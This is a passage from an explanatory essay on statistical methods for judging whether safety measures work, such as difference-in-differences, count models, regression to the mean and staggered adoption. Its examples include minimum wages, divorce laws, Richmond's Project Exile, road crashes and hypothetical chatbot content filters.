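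The choice of comparison group therefore matters as much here as it did in Buenos Aires. Linden uses the example of California's Proposition 99, a 1988 ballot measure that added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and paid for campaigns against smoking. One method he describes tests each of 38 other states against California and keeps those whose level and slope before the measure did not differ significantly from California's. A state with erratic figures passes this test easily, which is the same weakness Roth found in tests of earlier trends.

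### What replaces parallel trends

A difference in trends doesn't require the two groups to have been moving in parallel. It requires the gap between their slopes to have persisted if nobody had introduced the measure. Mora and Reggio (2012), in *A Simple Regression Model for the Policy Effect*, call this assumption "parallel growths". In the simplest case, with two periods before the measure and one after, the counterfactual is

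T4 + (T4 − T3) + [(C5 − C4) − (C4 − C3)],

where T and C are the treated and comparison groups' rates in the numbered quarters. In words, it is the treated group's last rate, plus its last change, plus however much the comparison group's change has sped up or slowed down. For A that is 16 + 2 + 0 = 18. Parallel trends, starting from the same quarter, would give 16 + 0 = 16.

The two counterfactuals agree only if both groups changed by the same amount just before the measure. Otherwise at least one is wrong, and the data from before the measure aren't enough to tell which.

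Researchers often switch from assuming parallel trends to assuming parallel growth without saying so. They do this when they add a separate straight-line trend for each group, a routine robustness check in economics. Mora and Reggio used a more flexible model to redo 13 estimates from nine published papers. Of the 11 estimates that were originally statistically significant, 5 stayed significant under parallel trends and 3 under parallel growth.

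Some of those losses reflect noise rather than mistakes in the original papers, and many of the new estimates were statistically compatible with the published ones. If every quarterly rate has an independent random error of the same size, the double subtraction in the formula above has three times the error variance of a single subtraction, so its standard error is about 1.7 times as large.

The assumption is attractive when groups clearly grow at different rates. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) uses the example of workers who lose their jobs, whose earnings may already have been on a different path from those of workers who kept theirs. Standard software such as Cai and Xu's *DIDDESIGN* (2026) offers higher-order versions, which let the groups differ by a curve as well as a slope.

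The parallel growth assumption allows earlier trends to differ, but it isn't necessarily safer than assuming parallel trends, because it requires whatever made the slopes differ to keep working at the same strength after the measure. That is reasonable if the cause is known and steady, for example if A was gaining younger users at a constant pace. It is a poor assumption if B's rate was falling because engineers were working through a backlog of known faults, since the fall would stop when the backlog ran out. If the company acted because it was alarmed by a climbing rate, that climb may also have been about to end. In cases like these, parallel trends may be the better assumption even though the earlier slopes differed.

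### How far ahead a line can reach

Suppose the random error in each quarter's rate has a standard deviation of 1. A line fitted to the first four quarters then predicts the fifth with a standard error of about 1.2. The standard error rises to 2.5 for quarter 8 and 6.1 for quarter 16, because an error in the slope shifts the prediction more the further the line is extended. The average of the same four quarters has a standard error of 0.5 however far ahead the analyst applies it.

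Those figures rest on the assumption that the underlying trend is straight and would have stayed straight without the filter. If the slope would have changed by 0.5 a quarter anyway when the filter arrived, the projection is off by 2 in quarter 8 and by 6 in quarter 16.

A straight-line trend can also project an impossible incident rate below zero. B's trend reaches zero in quarter 13, so a filter that ended every incident on B for good would appear harmful from quarter 14 onwards. Fitting a constant percentage fall avoids this problem, but it also changes the estimated effect in earlier quarters. B's first four quarters then project a rate of about 12.3 in quarter 8, so the actual rate of 10 looks like an effect of −2.3, whereas the straight line showed no effect.

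Adding older data improves the estimate of the slope only if those years follow the same trend, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against including them otherwise. They also recommend outcomes that respond quickly. Coronary admissions suit the design because a smoking ban should affect them within months. Lung cancer takes far longer to develop, so the projected line would be unreliable by the time a ban could have affected cancer rates.

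### When the trend term swallows the effect

A segmented regression fits separate slopes before and after the measure. The routine robustness check described above usually fits one straight trend to each group over the whole period, plus a single constant jump for the measure. Its estimate can be badly wrong when the effect builds up or fades.

A service might have a rate of 20 in each of the four quarters before a filter is introduced, then 19, 17, 15 and 13 in the next four, while the comparison service stays flat. The earlier trends were parallel, and the difference-in-differences of −4 is the correct average effect. Adding a linear trend for the treated service changes the estimated effect to exactly 0. The best-fitting slope is −1 a quarter, the average of 0 before the filter and −2 after it. The midpoints of the two periods are four quarters apart, so the trend accounts for the entire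 fall of 4.

Meer and West (2015), in *Effects of the Minimum Wage on Employment Dynamics*, argue that this has happened in research on minimum wages. If a higher minimum wage slows hiring rather than causing immediate layoffs, its effect on employment builds up over years, and controlling for state trends absorbs it. Many of the studies that controlled for these trends had found little or no effect. In three sets of administrative data, Meer and West found that minimum wages reduced job growth over several years. Economists still disagree about minimum wages, but controlling for trends can hide a gradual effect whether or not minimum wages have one.

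A fading effect produces the opposite error. If the service's rate falls from 20 to 14 when the filter is introduced, then rises to 16, 18 and 20 over the next three quarters, the true average effect is −3. The fitted trend is now +1 a quarter, and the estimated effect is −7.

The best-known real case, unilateral divorce, is of this second kind. Between 1968 and 1988, 29 American states began to allow one spouse to divorce without the other's consent. Leora Friedberg found almost no effect on divorce rates when she allowed only for fixed differences between states and years. When she also gave each state its own trend, she found a lasting rise of 0.447 divorces per 1,000 people a year, compared with an average of 4.6. Wolfers (2006), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?*, traced the difference between her two results to the trend terms.

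In California, for example, the divorce rate relative to other states jumped after the 1970 reform, returned to its old level by about 1980, and stayed lower for the next decade. Friedberg's data began in 1968, only two years before the reform, so the regression estimated California's trend mostly from the years after it. The estimated trend fell steeply, although the rate had been level or rising slightly before the reform. Compared with that falling trend, California's later divorce rate looked high for twenty years.

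Wolfers extended the data back to 1956, which gave the regression a real pre-reform trend to fit. He also replaced the single jump with a separate effect for each two-year stretch since the reform, so the trend no longer had to account for the rise and fall. With these changes, the laws appeared to have added roughly 0.2 to 0.3 divorces per 1,000 people a year for about a decade, whether or not he included straight-line state trends. The effect after that decade was much less certain.

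Even this may be overstated. Lee and Solon (2011) varied the estimation method and the form of the model, found Wolfers's results "extremely fragile", and concluded that the effect of the laws was still unclear. They add that a difference-in-differences study has less information for estimating the effect when it allows the effect to change over time, and even less when it also includes a separate trend for each unit.

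An event-study plot is a good first check because it shows whether the groups were drifting apart before the measure or only afterwards. When an effect keeps growing, Feng and colleagues advise asking whether it continues an earlier trend or whether later policies are causing it. If the gap between the groups had been steady for years before the measure, adding a trend term is more likely to remove part of the effect than to correct a bias.

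### Straight lines before and after a law

Some political arguments rely on records like B's, which fell at the same steady rate before and after the filter. Workplace deaths in the United States fell steadily before and after the creation of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and air pollution fell before and after a landmark clean-air law. Some people conclude that the laws did nothing. Doctor Skeptic, a medical blog, makes a similar argument about Australia, where road deaths fell by 34% between 1970 and 1977. Many people credited the 1973 seat-belt law, but the blog's longer series shows at most a slight dip around that year.

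This is a fair criticism of a simple before-and-after comparison. A change of −8, like B's, is no evidence that a law worked if the rate was already falling that fast. It is harder to say whether the straight line shows that the law *failed*. Scott Alexander discusses that question in *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs* on Slate Star Codex.

His air pollution graph has a more basic problem. A commenter pointed out that it marks the 1990 amendments, but regulators had set the standards for the four pollutants in the graph during the 1970s, under the Clean Air Act of 1970. If so, the graph compares two regulated periods and can't show what the act did.

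With the right date, the line would still mean that the law was useless if the rate would have kept falling anyway, say because workers were leaving mines for offices at a steady pace. But the fall might have been about to stall. If B's rate would have stayed at 18 without the filter, the filter's effects were −2, −4, −6 and −8, an average of −5. Both the difference in averages (−8) and the segmented regression (0) would then be wrong.

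Alexander compares this to Moore's Law, the long, regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The line doesn't visibly bend at the invention of deep-ultraviolet laser photolithography, a way of printing smaller circuits, or at any other advance. These inventions made smaller transistors possible, but by the reasoning of the safety law's critics, none of them mattered. Companies had come to expect a certain pace and put in more effort wherever progress was slipping.

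Clean air could work the same way. Alexander imagines voters who insist on air that is 2% cleaner every year. After a very good year, campaigners lose interest, and after a bad one, frightened politicians pass a new law. The Clean Air Act would be one of the tools that kept the trend line straight, and without it the politicians would have used another.

One reader replied that in this case the act made no difference, because pollution would have fallen just as far without it. Alexander answered that the substitute might have been less efficient. Much of their disagreement is about what "without the act" means. The act's effect on pollution could be zero if the comparison allows others to respond to its absence, but large if it assumes that nothing takes the act's place. A legislator deciding whether to repeal a law needs the comparison that includes those responses, while an engineer testing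 whether a chimney filter works needs the one that leaves them out.

If something does keep the trend steady, a law's benefits may appear in other outcomes. Cleaner technology might spare car makers a stricter rule and so make cars cheaper or, if they keep prices fixed, leave them more money for safety. Harms can shift too. Doctor Skeptic mentions reports that pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose after seat belts were introduced, which some people attribute to drivers taking more risks. Alexander worries that this kind of reasoning could excuse any failed policy. The law's defenders can guard against this by naming the other outcome, and the direction it should move, before they look at the data.

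The most useful evidence would come from places that passed the law at different times or never passed it. If rates kept falling at the old pace without the law or any other new effort, the law probably added little, but if they levelled off, it probably kept rates falling where it was in force. Within one country, researchers can compare the pollutants or workplace hazards that the law covered with those it left alone. They can also check whether factories changed anything to comply. A repeal also helps, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues list the withdrawal of a measure among the ways to strengthen an interrupted time series.

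To test whether a safety measure replaced other efforts, researchers have to measure those efforts directly. For a vaccine that doesn't change the rate at which a disease is already declining, one of Alexander's commenters suggests counting things like the families in quarantine or the cattle that farmers destroy because one animal was infected. If those numbers drop sharply while the disease keeps falling at the usual rate, the vaccine has replaced more burdensome precautions. The same test applies to seat belts. Doctor Skeptic reports that road deaths fell as fast or faster in countries without seat-belt laws, which is better evidence against the laws than Australia's own trend. But that evidence would be weaker if those countries did more than Australia to improve their roads and vehicles over the same years.

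## How can an effect be detected when incidents are rare?

A 34% fall in a country's road deaths is far too large to be due to chance. But a city may have only 70 murders a year, and a chat service may have a handful of serious incidents or none. Counts that small can change a lot by chance. The comparisons described so far still work on them, but the analyst has to model the chance variation and decide whether to subtract the counts or divide them.

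### Models for counts

Suppose every session on a chat service has the same 1-in-500,000 chance of an incident, whatever happens in the other sessions. In a month with two million sessions, the expected number of incidents is 4. When the expected number is μ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k:

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

If monthly incident counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ = 4, about 9% of months will have at most one incident and about 5% will have eight or more, even if nothing about the service changes. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation is √μ. That is half the expected count when μ is 4 and a twentieth of it when μ is 400.

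The difference-in-differences regression has a version for counts:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + α + β × Treated + γ × After + δ × (Treated × After).

Statisticians call log(exposure) the offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, so twice as many sessions means twice as many expected incidents, and the other terms describe the incident rate. Because the equation is in logs, δ measures a ratio instead of a difference:

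e^δ = (treated rate after ÷ treated rate before) ÷ (comparison rate after ÷ comparison rate before).

The effect can be expressed as a ratio of rate ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.8 means that the treated group's rate was 20% lower than it would have been without the measure. Wilson (2022) proposed this ratio in *The Relative Incident Rate Ratio Effect Size for Count-Based Impact Evaluations* for crime-prevention studies that report only four counts, one before and one after in each of two areas.

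In a simple Poisson comparison, precision depends only on the total counts. In *Poisson designs and Minimum Detectable Effects*, the crime researcher Wheeler (2024) simulated 20 periods in which a treated area had 139 incidents and a control area had 187. A regression on all 40 counts and a regression on the two totals gave the same estimate and standard error. An analyst therefore can't gain precision by splitting monthly counts into daily ones.

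The offset can mislead if incidents do not rise in proportion to exposure. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a study of 2.9 million crashes in Ohio, estimated that crashes rose with traffic raised to a power between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the class of road. With a power of 0.6, doubling the traffic raises crashes by only 52%, so the crash rate per vehicle falls by 24%. If a safety measure was introduced while traffic doubled, an analyst using the offset would attribute that fall to the measure, unless traffic had also doubled on the comparison roads.

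Real counts also tend to vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, which is known as overdispersion. Texas A&M's *Fundamentals and Data Collection Part 2* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of 100 intersections with the same traffic and layout. Their underlying risks still differ, because different people drive through them. If those risks follow a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive numbers), the crash counts follow a negative binomial distribution, with a variance of

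μ + μ²/φ.

The smaller φ is, the more the sites differ. With μ = 4 and φ = 5, the variance is 7.2 instead of 4, and an analyst who assumed a Poisson distribution would report a standard error about a quarter too small. Incidents that arrive in clusters also make the Poisson standard error too small. If one user posts a way around a chatbot's filter and fifty others try it that evening, those fifty incidents give the company much less information than fifty independent ones would.

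### Fewer incidents by subtraction, more by division

Suppose two services have equal and constant exposure, and one of them adds a filter.

| | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated service | 100 | 80 | −20 | 0.8 |
| Comparison service | 20 | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Estimated effect | | | −10 | 1.6 |

Incidents fell from 100 to 80 in the treated service and from 20 to 10 in the comparison service. The filter prevented 10 incidents if we compare the changes by subtraction, but raised the incident rate by 60% if we compare them by division. Both calculations are correct, but they use different counterfactuals, as in Vienna. If the treated service would have had 10 fewer incidents without the filter, like the comparison service, then 80 is better than the expected 90. If its incidents would have halved, then 80 is much worse than the expected 50.

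One counterfactual assumes that the two groups' average rates would have changed by the same amount, and the other assumes that they would have changed by the same percentage. Both can be right only if the groups started at the same average rate or neither rate would have changed. Here the comparison service started at a fifth of the treated service's rate, and its rate then halved, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

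Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that parallel trends holds on every scale that keeps outcomes in the same order only if, without the measure, the whole distribution of outcomes would have shifted in the same way in both groups. In practice, this means that the measure was as good as randomly assigned, that neither group's distribution would have changed over time, or that each group is a mixture of units for which one or the other is true. The result applies to outcomes that a researcher transforms unit by unit, for example by taking the log of each hospital's rate before averaging.

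Their example of a mixture is a workforce in which half the workers are young and half are older. The young workers' pay changes over time but is the same in both groups, while the older workers' pay differs between the groups but never changes. Average pay rises by 10.47 in both groups, and the average of log pay rises by 0.50 in both. The ratio of rate ratios still doesn't work here, because it compares the group averages themselves, which rise by 46% in one group and 20% in the other.

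Researchers can test a consequence of the condition. They add the change in the comparison group's distribution to the treated group's earlier distribution and check whether the result is possible. When Roth and Sant'Anna did this for American states that raised their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015, the calculation implied a negative number of workers earning between about $5 and $7 an hour. Parallel trends therefore could not hold on every scale, and a researcher would have to defend their choice of scale. When Roth and Sant'Anna used 2010 as the starting year, they found no problem. Passing the test doesn't prove that the scale is unimportant, for the same reasons that passing a test of earlier trends doesn't prove that the trends were parallel.

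Asking why the groups started at different levels helps in choosing a scale. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) argue in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* that every difference-in-differences study should answer this question and explain why the cause of the gap would not also affect the trends. If the treated service has five times as many incidents because its users make five times as many risky requests, a better underlying model would probably cut incidents on both services by the same percentage, so the comparison should use division. If the extra 80 incidents come from a fault that only the treated service has, a better model might remove the same number of incidents from each service without affecting those 80, so the comparison should use subtraction.

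A longer record can help too. In Wheeler's example, crimes in a treated area drop from 50 to 40. If crimes in the control area drop from 60 to 50, the areas are parallel in levels, and if they drop from 60 to 48, they are parallel in ratios. These are hard to tell apart in noisy data. It is safest to use a comparison group that started at nearly the same rate, since subtraction and ratios then give nearly the same answer. A comparison group with almost no incidents is a poor choice for subtraction, because its count can't fall far enough to match a large fall elsewhere.

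The choice between assuming that the two areas would have changed by equal numbers or by equal percentages without the programme should not depend on which figure a decision-maker wants. Wheeler prefers counts for judging whether a programme is worth its cost, since a 35% reduction prevents 70 crimes where there were 200 but only 7 where there were 20. That is a reason to report the number prevented, but it isn't evidence that the two areas would have changed by equal numbers.

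### What a few dozen incidents can establish

Suppose a treated service goes from 40 incidents to 20 while its comparison service has 40 in both periods, again with equal exposure. The ratio of rate ratios is (20/40) ÷ (40/40) = 0.5, so the filter seems to have halved the incident rate. The log of a Poisson count has a variance of roughly 1 divided by the count, and the four variances add up:

standard error of the log ratio = √(1/40 + 1/20 + 1/40 + 1/40) = 0.354.

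The log of 0.5 is −0.693. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back from logs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 1.00. Even if parallel trends held exactly and the counts were not overdispersed, the filter may have prevented anywhere from none to about three quarters of the incidents.

A bigger comparison group would narrow the interval only up to a point. Even if the group were so large that it added no error, the interval would still be about 0.29 to 0.86, because the treated service had only 60 incidents in total.

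Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. Wheeler calculates that a simple comparison of two groups needs about 166 incidents in each for a 20% reduction to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Difference-in-differences uses four counts instead of two, so it needs about 330 incidents in each by the same calculation. Even then, a true reduction of 20% would reach statistical significance only about half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true effect as above it. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many incidents.

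Waiting longer after the measure doesn't always solve the problem, because the number of incidents before it is fixed. If there were 100 incidents in that earlier period, the standard error stays above 0.1 however long the analyst waits, and Wheeler points out that the analyst can never detect a reduction smaller than about 18%.

Low counts also make significant results unreliable. With counts like 40, 20, 40 and 40, the estimated reduction must be roughly 50% to be significant. If the filter actually prevents 20% of incidents, every study of this size that reports a significant benefit will exaggerate it at least twofold. If companies publish only their significant results, readers will see a series of filters that appear to halve incidents.

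### Catastrophes and near misses

For catastrophic incidents, the counts may all be zero. The ratio of rate ratios is then undefined, and the usual estimate of the rate, incidents divided by exposure, is zero. Quigley, Bedford and Walls (2007) call this estimate overly optimistic in *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes*. A service that has run for a billion sessions without a catastrophe could still have a true rate of up to about 3 per billion. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%.

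Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe happens once every ten years on average and a safety measure is introduced. Even if the measure does nothing, there is a 37% chance that the next ten years will pass without a catastrophe. It would take thirty quiet years to bring that chance down to 5%, and by then so much else would have changed that the old rate would be a poor guide to the counterfactual. A clean record after the measure is therefore very weak evidence that it prevents catastrophes. (It is equally weak evidence that the measure is useless.)

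The alternative is to count something more common that comes before a catastrophe, such as a near miss. If near misses include every dangerous event of a certain kind, whether or not it ended in disaster, then

catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that become catastrophes.

A measure that halves near misses also halves catastrophes, provided that the same share of near misses become catastrophes. This is plausible when luck largely decides which events end badly. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* evaluates a Baltimore programme that concentrated police and social services on a small number of people thought to be driving gun violence. It counts shootings as well as homicides, and estimates that these fell by about a third within 18 months in the first district to get the programme, relative to comparable neighbourhoods. Whether a victim dies can depend on a small difference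 in where the bullet hits or on how quickly an ambulance arrives, and the programme had no obvious influence on either.

Other measures work by changing the share of incidents that cause serious harm. Seat belts prevent deaths in crashes but don't prevent crashes, so an analyst who used crashes as a stand-in for deaths would find no benefit. The more worrying mistake is to find a large benefit where there is almost none. Suppose a chatbot's filter stops clumsy requests for help with a weapon but not skilled ones. Near misses would drop sharply, because most people who ask are clumsy, but the risk of catastrophe would hardly change if it came almost entirely from the few skilled people.

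Near misses are a good substitute for catastrophes when both have the same causes and the measure acts on those causes. Past records can show whether the ratio of catastrophes to near misses was stable, although this check is weak when there are very few catastrophes. The measure must also not change how near misses are reported, which can't be taken for granted.

### Standard errors that are too small

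The interval of 0.25 to 1.00 accounts only for chance variation in the counts. Each group's underlying rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the safety measure, and having more incidents does not average out these changes.

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, tested the usual standard errors on survey data about women's wages in American states. They invented laws and chose the states and dates at random. Because the laws did not exist, a sound method should find a significant effect for about 5% of them. The usual standard errors produced one for up to 45%.

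The cause was serial correlation, meaning that neighbouring periods resemble each other, which an interrupted time series analysis also has to allow for. If an invented law happens to start at the beginning of a run of high wages, it appears to have raised them. Incident rates can have similar runs, for example when a fault takes engineers several months to fix. The conventional formula assumes that each year is independent, but if 80% of each year's deviation carries over into the next, twenty years of data give about as much information about a state's average as three independent years would.

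One remedy is to average each group's figures over all the periods before the measure, and again over all the periods after it. This removes the repeated observations that made the standard error misleadingly small, and Bertrand and colleagues found that it works well even with few states. They found that standard errors that allow for any pattern of correlation within a state also work well, but only with at least a moderate number of states.

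With one treated group, even averaging leaves a difficulty. A single service's change after its filter shows nothing about how much that service would have drifted without one. The analyst has to learn this from the other groups, and a permutation test does so directly. The analyst pretends that each untreated group received the measure on the same date, calculates the effect for each, and sees where the real estimate ranks among these false ones. If a company has 20 services and the one with the filter shows the largest fall, the chance of that ranking would be 1 in 20 if the filter did nothing. Bertrand and colleagues recommend a test of this kind because it works whatever the sample size. (Studies that use synthetic control rank their placebo results in much the same way.)

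The test needs enough groups, because with only five services the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 5, however large the fall. It is also valid only if the treated group was no more likely than the others to show a large change. That condition fails if the treated service is small, because its rate varies more, or if it was given the filter because it had just had its worst quarter.

### Project Exile after a very bad year

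Regression to the mean is a bigger danger when incidents are rare, because small counts vary more by chance relative to their size. The best-documented case is Richmond's Project Exile, announced in February 1997. Federal prosecutors took over cases against felons caught with guns, who then faced five years in prison with no early release. Supporters credited the programme with a drop in gun homicides from 62 per 100,000 residents in 1997 to 39 in 1998.

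Raphael and Ludwig (2003), in *Prison Sentence Enhancements*, object to using 1997 as the baseline because Richmond's homicide rate jumped by 40% that year, and at least part of the jump would probably have disappeared anyway. Exile was officially running for ten months of 1997, so a critic could just as easily compare 1996 with 1997 and blame the programme for the rise. That would also be unfair, because federal gun convictions didn't increase until 1998, when they more than tripled. Raphael and Ludwig therefore left out 1997 and compared two-year averages. The table gives gun homicides per 100,000 residents.

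| Cities | 1995–96 | 1998–99 | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond | 50.55 | 34.92 | −15.63 | −31% |
| Other high-homicide cities | 32.50 | 25.88 | −6.62 | −20% |
| Neighbouring states | 16.24 | 12.80 | −3.44 | −21% |
| Eastern seaboard | 12.92 | 8.85 | −4.07 | −32% |
| Similar population | 9.63 | 6.28 | −3.35 | −35% |

Subtracting the change in the eastern seaboard cities from the change in Richmond gives a reduction of 11.6 gun homicides per 100,000, but the ratio of rate ratios is 1.01, which indicates no benefit. Raphael and Ludwig also plotted the changes in all cities with at least 100,000 people and complete data, in effect an informal permutation test, and found the same contrast between differences and ratios.

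They then found a reason in the previous decade to expect a large absolute fall in Richmond even without Exile. American cities where gun homicides had risen most between 1985–86 and 1995–96 saw the biggest falls afterwards. Richmond's rate had risen by about 22 per 100,000. Based on the other cities, a rise of that size predicts a later fall of 13.3 per 100,000, about 85% of the fall that occurred. The remaining 2.3 is well within the normal variation.

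Some of this pattern is regression to the mean in the strict sense. The 1995–96 figure is both the end of the earlier change and the start of the later one, so a city whose figure was high by chance in those two years will show a large rise followed by a large fall. But chance is unlikely to explain a rise that took a decade. Raphael and Ludwig suggest that the violence around crack cocaine, which had driven the rise, was subsiding, and that the cities with the most of it had the most room for a decline.

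The worst-hit cities may also have all responded with effective programmes of their own, in which case Exile could have worked and still looked ordinary. Raphael and Ludwig tested this by checking whether cities had fewer gun homicides when federal gun prosecutions increased, and found no clear relationship. They also compared adults with juveniles in Richmond, since few juveniles have the felony record needed to face the longer sentences. Adult homicide arrests rose relative to juvenile homicide arrests, the opposite of what Exile's supporters would expect.

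Exile may still have saved some lives. In a comment published with the chapter, the economist Steven Levitt estimated that the programme's 80 or so extra convictions a year might prevent two or three homicides annually. Richmond had around 70 gun homicides a year by the end of the decade, a number that varies by about 8 through chance alone. The study could rule out the large effect that supporters had claimed, but it had almost no chance of detecting one as small as Levitt thought plausible.

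In *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?*, Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005) later reached a somewhat different conclusion. They compared homicide trends in the 95 largest American cities, controlling for other conditions linked to violent crime, and found that Richmond's decline after Exile was significantly greater than in other large cities, though they add that the effect may have been small. Both studies can be right if Exile had a small effect, and neither supports crediting it with the whole fall of almost 40%.

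### Hauer's correction for bad years

Road engineers often face this problem because highway agencies tend to rebuild the sites that have recently had the most crashes, as Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar (2016) explain in *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration. The standard correction is the empirical Bayes method. British researchers introduced it in 1981 and Ezra Hauer later refined it, according to Texas A&M's *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021).

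The method estimates a site's expected number of crashes by mixing its own record with the average for similar sites:

expected crashes = w × μ + (1 − w) × y, where w = 1 / (1 + μ/φ).

Here y is the number of crashes the site had, and μ is the number a regression predicts for a site with its traffic, length and road type. φ is the negative binomial parameter from before, which describes how much supposedly similar sites differ. If they differ little, φ is large and w is close to 1, so the method treats an unusual count as mostly luck. If they differ a lot, the site's own record gets more weight. The formula gives the exact expected number of crashes if the sites' true risks follow a gamma distribution and the crashes at each site follow a Poisson distribution.

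*Beyond Empirical Bayes* gives the example of a one-mile stretch of rural road that had 12 crashes in a year when the model predicted 4, with φ = 5. The model's prediction gets a weight w of 5/9, or about 0.56, so the expected number of crashes is 0.56 × 4 + 0.44 × 12, or about 7.6.

Suppose the agency then installs better signs and the road has 7 crashes the next year. The signs appear to have cut crashes by 42% compared with the 12, but by only about 7% compared with the 7.6. If crashes on similar roads also fell by 10% that year, the agency should have expected about 6.8 crashes without the signs, so the apparent benefit disappears.

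A longer bad record is less likely to be luck, so the formula gives it more weight. If the same road had 36 crashes in three years when the model predicted 12, w would fall to 0.29 and the expected number would be about 9.6 a year. The method also avoids an over-optimistic estimate of zero for a road with no recorded crashes. If the model predicted 4 crashes in a year and none happened, the expected count would still be 2.2.

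Hauer, Harwood and colleagues write in *Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method* that the method makes estimates more precise and removes the bias from regression to the mean. Both benefits depend on the model of similar sites. Powers and Carson (2004) applied the method to roads in Montana in *Before-After Crash Analysis*, but they had few road segments and only two useful predictors, traffic and length, and their models fitted the data poorly. If the model leaves out whatever makes a site dangerous, such as a blind bend, the w × μ term pulls the estimate towards the number of crashes expected on roads that aren't really comparable.

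The method also corrects only for luck. It would have tempered Richmond's 1997 figure, but it wouldn't have predicted that the violence of the previous decade was about to subside, because the underlying risk itself changed. And it needs many similar sites to estimate μ and φ. Ohio has more than 400,000 road segments, but a company with two chat services has too few sites. If such a company adds a filter after a terrible month, it can still leave that month out and take the baseline from a longer period, as Raphael and Ludwig did with 1997.

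## What if the measure arrives in stages, or reaches only one group?

A company may add a filter to one service after another until all of them have it, so the comparison group keeps shrinking. Or it may add the filter to a single service that no other closely resembles. It seldom adds the filter to half its services on one day and permanently leaves the rest without it.

### When an early adopter becomes the comparison group

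Under staggered adoption, different groups receive the measure at different times. Suppose two services would both have stayed at 10 incidents per million sessions without a filter, and the filter lowers the rate by 2 in its first period and by 4 in its second.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (filter from period 2) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Late adopter (filter from period 3) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

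From period 1 to period 2, only the early adopter gains a filter, and the difference-in-differences is (8 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −2, which is correct. From period 2 to period 3, only the late adopter gains one. If the early adopter serves as the comparison group, the difference-in-differences is (8 − 10) − (6 − 8) = 0, though the filter's true effect on the late adopter is −2.

Parallel trends holds perfectly in this example. The estimate is wrong because the early adopter's fall from 8 to 6 is itself an effect of the filter, and the subtraction treats it as something that would have happened to the late adopter anyway. In general,

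estimate = late adopter's effect − change in the early adopter's effect over the same periods.

In this example, the estimate is −2 − (−2) = 0. If the filter's effect had been constant, the early adopter would have stayed at 8 and the estimate would have been the correct −2.

The usual regression for many groups and periods, which economists call two-way fixed effects, makes this comparison automatically. It gives each group and each period its own constant. Fitted to the six rates in the table, it gives an effect of −1. The true effects are −2 and −4 for the early adopter and −2 for the late one, so the estimate is smaller in magnitude than any of them.

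Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of every difference-in-differences the data allow between two groups and two periods. Some of these compare adopters with groups that never adopt, and some compare early adopters with groups that haven't adopted yet. The rest, which econometricians call "forbidden comparisons", compare late adopters with groups that already have the measure. In the example, the average is half of −2 plus half of 0. Larger groups get more weight, and so do groups that adopt near the middle of the study.

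The same −1 is also a weighted sum of the three true effects:

1 × (−2) − ½ × (−4) + ½ × (−2) = −1.

The regression gives the early adopter's effect in period 3 a negative weight, so a larger long-run reduction in incidents makes the filter look less effective. If the early adopter's rate had fallen to 2 in period 3 instead of 6, the regression would give +1, suggesting that the filter caused incidents even though it helped both services in every period they used it.

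*Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2023) shows such a reversal in simulated data. Groups of American states gain access to sulfa drugs, an early treatment for infection, in 1930, 1940 or 1945, and one group never does. Deaths from influenza and pneumonia fall steadily wherever the drugs arrive. In the regression, however, the drugs appear to *raise* mortality by 5.1 per 100,000 (p = 0.03). Comparing the 1940 adopters with the states that never adopted correctly gives about −25. Comparing the 1940 adopters with the 1930 adopters gives +54, and that comparison has 18% of the weight in the regression estimate.

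Event-study plots can also mislead. If the measure works better in some groups than in others that adopted it at a different time, the regression can mix later effects into the points before the start date. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* warns that those points may then differ from zero even though the trends were parallel, or be zero even though they weren't.

### Comparing only with groups that still lack the measure

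Analysts can fix this by choosing which comparisons to make instead of accepting the ones the regression makes by default. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) does this in four steps.

1. Sort the units into groups by the date on which they adopted the measure.
2. For one group and one later period, calculate how far the group's average rate has moved since the last period before it adopted.
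3. Subtract the change over the same periods among units that still lack the measure. The result is the average effect on that group in that period.
4. Repeat this for every group and period, then average the effects with weights that suit the question.

This gives −2 for the early adopter in period 2. It gives no estimate for period 3, because both services have the filter by then and there is no service without it to compare them with. Suppose the company has a third service that never gets the filter and stays at 10. The effects in period 3 are then −4 for the early adopter and −2 for the late one, and the average of all three effects is about −2.7. With the third service included, the two-way fixed effects regression gives −2. It no longer gives any effect a negative weight, but it gives the −4 a weight of zero.

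Averaging by time since adoption shows whether an effect grows or fades. Averaging by group shows whether the first adopters benefited most. That might happen if the company started with the services where it expected the filter to work best, and the early results would then be a poor forecast for the remaining services.

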